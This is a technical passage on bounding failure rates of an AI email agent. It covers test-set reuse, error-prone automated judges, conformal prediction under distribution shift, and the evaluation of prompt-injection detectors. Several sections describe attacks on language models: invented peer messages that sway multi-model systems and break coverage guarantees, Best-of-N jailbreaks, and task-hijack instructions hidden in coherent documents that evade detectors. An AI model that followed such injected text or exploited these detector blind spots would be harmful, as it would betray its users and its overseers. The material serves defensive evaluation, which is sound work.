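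Suppose the agent fails on 12 of the 1,000 emails in its first test. An engineer reads the failures, edits the agent's instructions and runs the same emails again. After several rounds, the agent passes on every email. The 0.3% bound doesn't cover an agent chosen this way. If the engineer had only added a special rule for each of the 12 emails, the agent would get a perfect score and still fail on about 1.2% of new emails.

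Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied how much error this kind of reuse can cause. In adaptive data analysis, someone chooses each question about a dataset, or query, after seeing the answers to earlier ones. A query might be how accurate a particular spam filter is on the n test emails. If the developer fixes k queries before seeing the data, the largest error among the answers grows like √(ln k / n). If later queries can depend on earlier answers, it can grow like √(k/n).

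The coin-tossing spam filters show the difference. On 1,000 test emails, half of them spam, the best of 100 filters will score about 54%, and the best of 1,000 about 55%. But a developer who sees the scores can reverse every filter that scored below 50% and then let all the filters vote. Each filter now does slightly better than chance on these particular emails, and voting combines these small advantages. A vote of 100 filters scores about 60% on the test emails and a vote of 1,000 about 79%, but both are still right only half the time on new emails.

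The square root of k also follows from the union bound. Suppose each query returns only a yes or a no. After k queries there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so a developer following a fixed strategy can end up with at most 2ᵏ different filters. In the bound for a finite class, ln|H| is then about 0.69k, and the margin grows like √(k/n). With 1,000 emails and 100 answers, the margin at 95% confidence is 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for 100 filters fixed in advance.

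The simplest remedy is a fresh test set for every round, but that soon becomes expensive. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout instead ("holdout" is another name for a held-out test set). The developer can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

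1. The developer submits a query, such as the accuracy of a new filter. Thresholdout computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout.

2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, Thresholdout returns the training answer. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.

3. If they differ by more, the filter has probably overfitted, meaning that it fits the training data better than it fits new data. Thresholdout returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget.

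4. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

The method relies on differential privacy, which researchers first developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. Under differential privacy, changing any one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible answers. A developer therefore learns almost nothing about individual holdout emails and can't tailor a filter to them. This allows the number of queries to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

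Dwork and colleagues tried this on synthetic data. They gave 20,000 examples random labels and 10,000 random attributes each, and put half of the examples in a holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then classified examples by a vote of the 500 strongest. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on this data, but this one scored over 63% on both the training half and the ordinary holdout. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did correlate with the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier through Thresholdout.

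The guarantee requires a very large holdout set, however. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use. Taken literally, their theorem needs about 1.4 million holdout examples to answer 100 queries to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. A hundred fresh test sets would need only about 42,000 examples in total. By this calculation, the reusable holdout needs fewer examples than fresh test sets only after about 3,000 queries. An engineer editing instructions by hand is unlikely to run that many, though an automated tuning program might.

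Real benchmarks have shown much less overfitting than the theory allows. Kaggle, a company that runs data-analysis competitions, lets competitors submit many models to one test set during a contest, then scores their final entries on a second, unused one. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores for more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had written in their earlier paper that such comparisons frequently revealed significant overfitting.

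The same year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, an image benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but those that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to reuse. The √(k/n) rate describes how much a developer could overfit by exploiting the answers efficiently, as in the voting example, and most developers apparently don't do this. This is only modestly reassuring for a zero-failure bound, because an engineer who keeps working until the last failure disappears is directly optimising the number used in the bound.

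### When the judge is wrong

Suppose an automated judge scores the agent's results, catching a share s of the real failures and never raising a false alarm. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate will be about sp, so a test with no recorded failures bounds sp instead of p. With 1,000 passes and a judge that catches 70% of failures, the bound on p rises from 0.3% to 0.3%/0.7, or about 0.43%. More tests would lower the 0.3% but leave the 70% unchanged. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, such as a leak through a calendar invitation, no number of tests will reveal how common it is.

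False alarms raise the measured failure rate. If the judge also flags a share f of correct results, the measured rate is sp + f(1 − p). For example, if the agent fails on one email in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten flagged emails will be fine.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human reviewers, who labelled 6,642 responses from four language models to harmful requests. An attack had altered most of the requests. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were right only slightly more than half the time. If a judge is right 55% of the time on such a sample, its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 90%.

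The judges' false alarms made some attacks look much more effective than they were. Best-of-N, for example, sends many random variations of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and counts as a success if the judge flags any response. Even a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag at least one of 1,000 harmless responses 63% of the time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

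*A Coin Flip for Safety* is less informative about successful attacks that judges overlook, because its human reviewers saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an automated judge can miss successful attacks by refusing to grade them. Their judge, a language model with safety training, refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Testing software could easily record these refusals as failed attacks, since the judge hadn't reported a success. But a second judge from another developer classified 167 of the 240 as successful attacks. The refusals were concentrated where the attacks worked best, and counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard. An automated judge for the email agent might likewise refuse to grade the messages that contain the most harmful injections.

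One of the two researchers also labelled 618 of the responses without seeing the automated verdicts. The researcher counted 494 successful attacks, of which the automated labels had caught 342, or 69%. Most of the 618 were responses on which the main grader had refused or given inconsistent verdicts, so the miss rate across all responses was probably lower.

The email company could check its judge by having people reread some of the results marked as passes, but a small check isn't enough to confirm a low failure rate. If people reread 300 randomly chosen passes and find no missed failures, the share of missed failures could still be as high as 1%, more than three times the 0.3% bound the company wants to defend. To rule out a share above that bound, they would have to reread about 1,000 passes, which is the entire test.

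## Conformal prediction and the exchangeability it needs

A bound on the failure rate shows the company how often its email agent fails overall, but not which emails it is likely to get wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives each input its own measure of uncertainty. It returns a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the coverage. The method works with any model and needs only exchangeability, so many researchers have used it to attach guarantees to language models.

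### From scores to a prediction set

Suppose the agent's first job is to sort each email into a category, such as refund, complaint, invoice or spam, and that the underlying model gives a probability for each category. Split conformal prediction, the version most people use in practice, turns these probabilities into prediction sets in four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that measures how badly category y fits email x. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.

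2. Collect a calibration set, here 99 emails that played no part in training the model. A person labels each one, and the company computes the score of the correct category.

3. Sort the 99 scores. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest. With n scores and a target of 1 − α, it is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

4. For a new email, include every category whose score is at or below the threshold.

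If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every category that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. An email that the model rates as 60% refund, 25% complaint, 10% invoice and 5% spam gets the set {refund, complaint}. The company could let the agent act alone when the set has one category and ask a person when it has more.

### The rank argument

To prove coverage, let S₁, …, S₉₉ be the calibration scores and S₁₀₀ the score of the new email's correct category. The company doesn't know S₁₀₀, but the prediction set contains the correct category exactly when S₁₀₀ is at or below the threshold. If there are no ties, this happens when at most 89 calibration scores are smaller than S₁₀₀, which puts S₁₀₀ among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, S₁₀₀ is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of coverage is 90%.

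The proof uses exchangeability only to show that the new email's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. This follows because every reordering of the scores has the same joint distribution. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. A useless model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets will contain most of the categories.

The threshold is the 90th score. The 89th is closer to 90% of 99, but by the same argument it would give only 89% coverage. Higher targets need more data. For 99.9% coverage, the company needs at least 999 calibration emails. With fewer, the required score would be past the end of the list, so every set would have to include every category.

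The company also has to fix the score before it looks at the calibration emails. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone tries two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration data. The guarantee no longer applies to the chosen model, for the same reason that the 0.3% bound no longer applies once an engineer tunes an agent on its test emails.

### What the 90% averages over

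The 90% is an average over both the new email and the draw of the calibration set. Once the company has drawn its 99 emails, its threshold and its coverage on future mail are fixed, and that coverage may be above or below 90%. If the emails are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of companies that followed the procedure correctly would end up with coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration emails, the standard deviation drops to about 1 point.

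A company that wants more assurance can use a stricter threshold, such as the 95th smallest of its 99 scores instead of the 90th. Its coverage will then be at least 90% for more than 95% of possible calibration sets. This guarantee has two numbers, like the bound on the failure rate, and it requires the emails to be independent. Exchangeability isn't enough, because the emails already drawn can determine the next one, as they did in the urn of 1,001 emails.

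Averaging over emails can hide worse problems. If a tenth of the mail is in Portuguese, the agent could have 0% coverage on that mail and 100% on the rest, and its overall coverage would still be 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives patients a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Statisticians call coverage averaged over all inputs *marginal coverage*. *Conditional coverage* is stronger, because it requires a coverage probability of at least 90% for each input.

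For a few groups known in advance, the company can calibrate separately, for example by collecting 99 Portuguese emails and computing a threshold from those alone. No useful method can provide a separate guarantee for every possible input without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

To prove this, suppose some method had 90% conditional coverage for every distribution. Pick any email x and any answer y, and add to the mail a tiny share of copies of x for which y is the correct answer. The method must include y in its set for these copies at least 90% of the time. But if the share is small enough, the copies will almost never appear in the calibration data, so the method must include y for x about as often without them. Since y could be any answer, every possible answer must be in the set at least 90% of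 the time. When the answer is a number, the prediction interval therefore has infinite expected length.

This result applies when each individual input has probability zero. That is nearly true of email, because almost every message longer than a few words is unique.

Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs. A simple way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if the misses, 1% of all inputs, all fall in one such group, they make up at most 10% of it. However, the prediction sets become much larger, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do meaningfully better. They find more room for improvement when the groups are restricted, for example to groups of similar patients.

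### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

A category comes from a short list, but a drafted reply could be any text, so a set of all the replies that might be correct would be too large to be useful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid this problem by shortening the answer. A language model splits its answer into separate claims, and a scoring rule rates how likely each is to be true. The system then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer.

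To set the threshold, people check the claims in the answers to a set of calibration questions. For each question, they find the lowest cutoff at and above which all the surviving claims are true. With 99 questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these cutoffs. By the rank argument, the filtered answer to a new question has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

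Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, labelling the claims by hand. Their best scoring rule generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim. On short biographies, where most of GPT-4's original answers contained at least one error, they could raise the share of error-free answers to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. They set each threshold using only 25 questions, and the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of the data.

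An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee can hold even when the answer is useless. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filter an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering at the 90% level removed nearly all of the answer, while filtering at 63% kept almost all of it. They also found that filtered answers were much less likely to be correct when the subject was probably rare in the model's training data. This is another example of the gap between marginal and conditional coverage, which they narrow by calibrating for groups of similar questions.

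Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the guarantee may be lost if the inputs change drastically. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested mismatched calibration data by filtering answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems.

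They also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. The test is harsh because the substitution makes the answers worse before any filtering starts. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but mostly by raising the threshold so far that many more answers came out empty.

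### When the questions stay the same

The rank argument is about scores, which depend on the model's settings as well as its inputs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and changed only temperature and quantization. Lower temperatures make a model's probabilities more extreme, and higher ones make them more even. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

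In an experiment with eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, the target coverage was 90%. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the models ran at a low temperature with 4-bit weights but were calibrated at other settings, coverage averaged 63.9%, and it fell to 50.8% for the worst choice of calibration settings. A low temperature can reduce coverage because it pushes the probability of an answer the model doubts even closer to zero. If that answer is correct, its score rises above a threshold that was high enough at the old temperature.

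The losses were smaller on three other datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target, so a company can't just add a fixed safety margin. It could instead calibrate under every setting it might use and keep the highest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, though it made the prediction sets larger. It accounts only for the settings the company calibrated under, and an outside provider could change others without notice.

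### Peer pressure

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, show that an attacker can also shift the scores without changing the questions. They studied systems in which several language models read each other's answers before giving their own. The main experiments used four open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They calibrated on the answers each model gave when working alone, using 1 minus the model's probability as the score. They then showed each model the same questions followed by six invented messages from other participants, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)."

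Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when all six messages gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when the messages disagreed or all gave the correct answer. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, the drop was larger, to 69.8%.

In Hu and Su's illustration of the mechanism, calibration sets a threshold of 42%, and the prediction set includes every answer with at least that probability. A model working alone gives the correct option 55%, so the set includes it. After reading the messages, the model gives the correct option 25% and the wrong one 70%, so the set contains only the wrong answer. In the real data, the threshold shared by the four models was far lower, at 0.04%, because the models were often confidently wrong even when alone. The messages still pushed about a fifth of the correct answers below it.

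The proof requires the new score to be equally likely to hold any rank among all the scores. Here the calibration scores come from models working alone and the new score comes from a model under pressure. The new score tends to be larger than the others, so the requirement isn't met.

#### A targeted attack

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities into a single pooled predictor. Its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7% when every question came with wrong messages. The drop was concentrated on questions where the pooled predictor gave the correct answer a probability barely high enough to keep it in the set. On the tenth of questions immediately above the threshold, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. Barber and colleagues' result allows such uneven coverage, but here coverage was close to the target until the attack.

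Hu and Su describe the overall figure of 76% as reassuring to someone monitoring the system. It shouldn't be, since it is 14 points below the target. The attack is harder to notice when it affects only some of the questions. Hu and Su simulated attackers who don't know the correct answers and who put pressure on just 10% of the questions:

| How the attacker chooses questions | Change in coverage on those questions |
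|---|---|
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | −40.2 points |
| Largest prediction sets | −37.9 points |
| Lowest confidence reported by a separate model | −36.4 points |
| At random | −14.3 points |

The attack that used the system's own confidence lowered coverage on the chosen questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Even without an attack, the pooled predictor's coverage had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across random splits of the data. A company that measured 86% could easily attribute the drop to an unlucky calibration set, and it could measure coverage only if it knew the correct answers.

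The attack can also defeat a rule that lets a system act without asking a person only when its prediction set has one answer. Wang and colleagues proposed this rule earlier in 2026 to make debates between models safer. Hu and Su applied it to the questions on which the messages had changed the pooled predictor's top answer from right to wrong. In 12% of these cases, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system acted on it. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B on its own, which was the largest model they tested and the most confident before receiving any messages.

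#### Why the usual repairs fail

Statisticians can sometimes correct for a change in the inputs by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more likely in deployment than in calibration. Here each question is equally likely in both, so every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect.

The company could instead count the messages as part of the input, so that the input does change. But no weighting of the calibration examples can show how the models behave after reading messages, because none of the examples contain any. Hu and Su add that the attacker writes the messages and can change them in response to any estimate the company makes, so there is no fixed distribution to weight towards.

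Calibrating each model separately didn't solve the problem either. Under pressure, coverage was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama and 74% for Mistral, while Gemma stayed at 90%. Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident when working alone, but the messages lowered Qwen's average probability for the correct answer by 0.75 and Gemma's by only 0.15. Testing a model under pressure is therefore a better guide to its vulnerability than its confidence or accuracy on ordinary questions.

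Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored the pooled predictor's coverage to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% with ordinary calibration and no pressure. The company would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect.

#### How far the result extends

The study tested only open models released in 2024, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown. Gemma's overall coverage didn't fall, which suggests the effect depends heavily on how developers train a model. The questions were all multiple choice, and the results apply to one scoring rule. Hu and Su tried another common rule, adaptive prediction sets, but its sets nearly always contained all four options, so the correct answer had little chance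 of being left out.

They also wrote the messages into the models' input themselves and didn't attack a working system. To do the same to the email company, an outsider would need to plant text where the agent looks for other opinions, such as in notes from other agents or a shared document that customers can edit.

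## When deployment differs from the test

If the email agent's mail changes after the test, the 0.3% bound on its failure rate no longer applies. A weaker bound may still hold, and how weak it is depends on how much the new mail differs from the old. Every method for calculating the weaker bound requires some knowledge of the new mail that the test can't supply.

### Measuring the difference

Let P be the distribution of the test emails and Q the distribution of the emails the agent handles in deployment. Suppose for now that the agent and the correct answer for each email stay the same, so only the mix of emails changes.

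The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in the probability they give any event. Failure is an event, so the failure rate can rise by at most this distance. Suppose the company tests only English emails and then opens its office in Brazil, after which a tenth of the mail is in Portuguese. If the English mail stays as it was, the total variation distance is 10 percentage points, and the company can claim only that the agent fails on at most 10.3% of emails. This bound keeps a very low failure rate low only if the shift is tiny. For example, it guarantees that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 won't rise above 2 in 10,000 only if the distance is at most 1 in 10,000.

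The density ratio compares the two distributions email by email. It is Q(x)/P(x), the number of times likelier an email x is in deployment than in the test. If f(x) is the probability that the agent fails on x, the failure rate in use is

Σ Q(x)f(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] · P(x)f(x).

If no email is more than 100 times as likely in use as in the test, this sum is at most 100 times the test failure rate. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in the test could therefore rise to at most 1 in 100 in use. It reaches 1 in 100 only if every failure occurs on an email that has become 100 times as likely.

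Either measure can give the tighter bound, depending on the shift. Suppose an agent failed on 0.3% of test emails, and the share of mail in Portuguese then rises from a tenth to half. The total variation distance is 40 points, so it gives a useless bound of 40.3%. The largest density ratio is 5, so it gives a bound of 1.5%. Now suppose one rare kind of email rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and little else changes. For an agent that failed on 1 in 10,000 test emails, the density ratio gives a bound of 1%, while the total variation distance gives about 0.11%.

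If deployment includes emails that the test could not have contained, the density ratio is infinite, so it gives no bound. The total variation distance still gives a bound of 10.3% in the first Brazilian example, but only because it allows for the agent failing on every Portuguese email.

### A bound for a new domain

The company could collect unlabelled emails from Brazil and try to measure the shift directly. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) points out that nobody can accurately estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. Almost every email is unique, so two samples of 10,000 emails will share almost no messages, whether they come from the same distribution or completely different ones.

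They therefore use a coarser measure, which ignores differences that don't matter to the classifiers under study. Take a class H of rules that label each email as spam or safe. For any two rules in H, compare how often they disagree on the old mail (the source) with how often they disagree on the new mail (the target). The largest change, over all pairs of rules, is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the divergence, d. For any rule h in H, their bound is

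target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

To define λ, let h* be the rule in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error. That smallest sum is λ. The proof takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong about a target email, then either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target emails.

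2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree on source emails.

3. If h and h* disagree about a source email, one of them is wrong. They therefore disagree on source emails at a rate no higher than the sum of their source errors. Adding everything up gives the source error of h, ½d, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

The company can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell old emails from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is small. But the estimate is rough. Even for a class with a VC dimension of 10, the theorem adds 57 percentage points for sampling error at 95% confidence with 10,000 unlabelled emails from each domain, and 7 points with a million from each. A bound this loose can't support a claim about failure rates below 1%.

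A larger sample of unlabelled emails doesn't help estimate λ, because λ includes the target error of h*, which depends on the correct answers for the new mail. Suppose a filter decides which refund requests to approve, and the company shortens its refund period, which changes the correct answer for 5% of emails. Customers write exactly as before, so the divergence is zero. But every rule gets each of those emails wrong either before or after the change, so λ is at least 5%. The company could discover this only by labelling new emails. With enough labels to estimate λ, it could measure the filter's error on the new mail directly and wouldn't need the bound.

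Ben-David and colleagues explicitly assume that some rule does well in both domains, and they treat adaptation as sensible when λ is small. Later theorists haven't found a general way round the problem. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) mark most of the bounds they list as containing a term that can't be estimated. They also list several impossibility results for learners that have only unlabelled data from the new domain.

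### Why no method can cover unseen inputs

Suppose 10% of the mail an agent receives in deployment is in Portuguese. English test data can't distinguish an agent that handles all of that mail correctly from one that fails on all of it, and this limits every possible bound.

The test results follow the same distribution in both worlds, so any procedure for computing a bound gives the same bounds with the same probabilities in both. In the world where the agent fails on Portuguese, a correct bound is at least 10%, so a procedure with 95% confidence must report 10% or more in at least 95% of tests. It must then do so just as often in the world where the agent works perfectly. The company could learn from unlabelled emails that 10% of its mail is in Portuguese, but not whether the agent fails on those emails.

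The problem also affects inputs that are merely rare under the test distribution P. If a kind of email makes up 1 in 100,000 messages, a test of 1,000 emails has a 99% chance of containing none.

The company can get a lower bound only by assuming something about how the agent's performance in English relates to that in Portuguese. That assumption may be reasonable for a model trained on both languages, but it is a claim about the model, and the English test provides no evidence for it.

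### How much coverage drift can cost

Conformal prediction loses coverage gradually under a small shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bounded the loss without assuming that the data are exchangeable. If the examples are independent, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration example i and that of the new example, then

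loss of coverage ≤ 2 Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight that the method gives to example i. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of n calibration examples a share of 1/(n + 1). The factor of 2 arises because the proof swaps the new example with an old one, which changes the distribution in two positions.

The formula suggests giving less weight to older data. Suppose each example counts for 99% as much as the next one, and the distribution moves by at most 0.01 percentage points with each new example. The loss of coverage is then at most 2 points. After a sudden change of any size, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ once k new examples have arrived, which is about 5 points after 300. But giving older data less weight means the company calibrates on less data, so its prediction sets tend to be larger. Giving every old example zero weight removes the loss completely, but the prediction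 set then contains every possible answer.

Barber and colleagues tested this on records of electricity use in New South Wales and Victoria from 1996 to 1999. They used the price and demand in each state to predict how much electricity passed between the two. The data were 3,444 readings taken between 9 a.m. and noon, and each prediction was calibrated on the earlier readings. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered the true value 85.2% of the time. Most of the loss came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were harder to predict. Shuffling the readings randomly, which made them exchangeable, raised coverage to 89.9%. With the readings in their original order, giving less weight to older data raised coverage to 89.0%.

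The shuffled test changed only the order of the readings, so it isolates the cause. The 85.2% average also understates the problem for anyone who used the predictions during the bad stretch.

The weights can help even when the company has only a rough idea of how its mail is changing. But to state a guaranteed coverage level, the company needs an upper bound on the distances dᵢ and must choose the weights without looking at the data. Barber and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution that bears no resemblance to the old one.

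### Reweighting the calibration data

If the company knows the density ratio, it can correct for a change in the mix of inputs. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration score by the density ratio of its input, so that the weighted scores resemble those expected in deployment.

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration emails are in Portuguese, matching their share under P, but half of the emails in deployment are. Each Portuguese calibration email gets a weight of 5, and each of the others gets 5/9. The method also gives the new email a weight equal to its density ratio and treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. The calibration weights add up to 100, so a new email with a density ratio above about 11 has more than 10% of the total weight. The threshold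 is then infinite and the prediction set includes every category, which is sensible because the calibration data barely represent such an email.

Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Here it is 36, so the 100 emails provide about as much information as 36 drawn from the new mix.

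Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to make some conditions more common and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Reweighting with the true density ratio raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

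The guarantee replaces exchangeability with three premises. The correct answer for a given input must follow the same distribution in deployment as in calibration, which rules out the refund example. Every input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in calibration. The company must also know the density ratio.

Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs and converting its probabilities into ratios, and coverage was 91.0%. But each measurement had only five input variables, and one of their two classifiers, logistic regression, assumed exactly the form of shift that they had created. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of coming from deployment, which implies an infinite ratio, so they capped its probabilities at 99%. Emails can differ in far more ways than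 wing measurements, and a classifier could easily separate two periods of mail by a product name or a date. Barber and colleagues also warn that the company can lose its coverage guarantee by reweighting, even when the mail hasn't changed, unless the weights are fixed in advance.

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies reweighting to the method that deletes doubtful claims from a language model's answer. It keeps re-estimating the density ratio as new questions arrive. The paper proves a limit on the gap between the actual rate of false information and the target, and this limit shrinks to zero as the numbers of rounds and calibration examples grow. CoFact outperformed existing methods in tests on medical questions, questions based on Wikidata and prompts from real users. It still depends on estimating the ratio well and on the shift being confined to the questions, although Hu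 and colleagues describe it as bypassing exchangeability. Because the guarantee improves over many rounds, it also offers the least assurance just after a sudden change, when the company most needs it.

### Guarantees for any distribution

In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that seems to remove these limits. It covers any joint distribution of the calibration and deployment data that has a probability density, including one in which each input depends on everything before it.

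The proof generalizes the rank argument. Suppose someone knows the 99 calibration emails and one new email, with their correct answers, but not which of the 100 is new. If the emails are exchangeable, each has a 1% chance of being the new one. Otherwise, each email's chance is the sum of f over every ordering that puts it last, divided by the sum over all orderings. Weighting the scores by these chances gives a prediction set with the promised coverage.

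Computing the weights for 100 emails in this general form means evaluating f for 100! orderings, a number with 158 digits. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical and, more fundamentally, that f is usually unknown, which is why people want distribution-free methods. If the company knew f in full, it could calculate the probability of each answer for the next email and choose a 90% set directly, without calibration. The theorem proves that a valid prediction set exists, but applying it to the email agent requires knowing the exact distribution of all the mail, which is harder to determine than how the mail has changed.

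The result is useful when the system causes the shift. Prinster and colleagues studied a program that designs proteins by repeatedly choosing which one to measure next. The program sets the probability of each choice, so those parts of f are known, and the unknown relation between a protein and its measured quality cancels out of the weights. An exact calculation with 32 starting proteins and five rounds still involves about 52 million terms, so they used an approximation that keeps only the most recent rounds. Its coverage stayed above the target, while the coverage of simpler methods fell below it, although some of the intervals were infinitely wide. The email company doesn't set the probabilities of its incoming mail, so it can't calculate the weights this way.

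### Prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar attacks

The company might put a detector in front of its agent to block prompt injections. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three public detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while testing the detector on inputs unlike those prompts.

The new inputs were emails and tables. Of these, 778 were harmless. Another 150 ended with an instruction that hijacked the model's task, for example by making it reply in code or in another language. The table also shows how many of 263 ordinary injections, written as standalone prompts, each detector missed at the same threshold:

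| Detector | False alarms on harmless documents | Standalone injections missed | Hijacks in documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 54.8% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 14.5% | 53.2% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 2.7% | 83.7% | 96.7% |

Calibration had set only the false-alarm rate, which rose from 1% to between 2.7% and 39.7% when the detectors moved from prompts to documents. The miss rates also rose, but the detectors were already missing more than half of the standalone injections, so the shift explains only part of their failure. Not every shift was harmful, since the detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreak prompts, which resemble the attacks they are designed to catch.

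A further experiment suggests that documents cause trouble because coherent text around an instruction lowers its attack score. ProtectAI-v2 gave some harmless-sounding hijack instructions an average attack probability of 52% on their own but 7% inside a document. Length wasn't the reason, since the instructions scored 0.7% when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text and 60% with the same amount of meaningless padding.

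All three thresholds were below 3%, so the detectors missed an attack only when they scored it below 3%, and their confidence in every miss had to be above 97%. The average confidence of at least 99% that Biswas emphasizes is therefore less informative than it sounds.

Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. Researchers often summarize a detector with the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is chance. On the hijacks, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, so no threshold would make it useful. Biswas also used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector. It missed 80.5% of the hijacks at its fixed threshold, but its AUROC was 0.91. It could therefore separate attacks from harmless documents fairly well, and a threshold set on documents would have caught many more. The company would need examples from the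 new setting to find that threshold.

### Safety routing with whole categories held out

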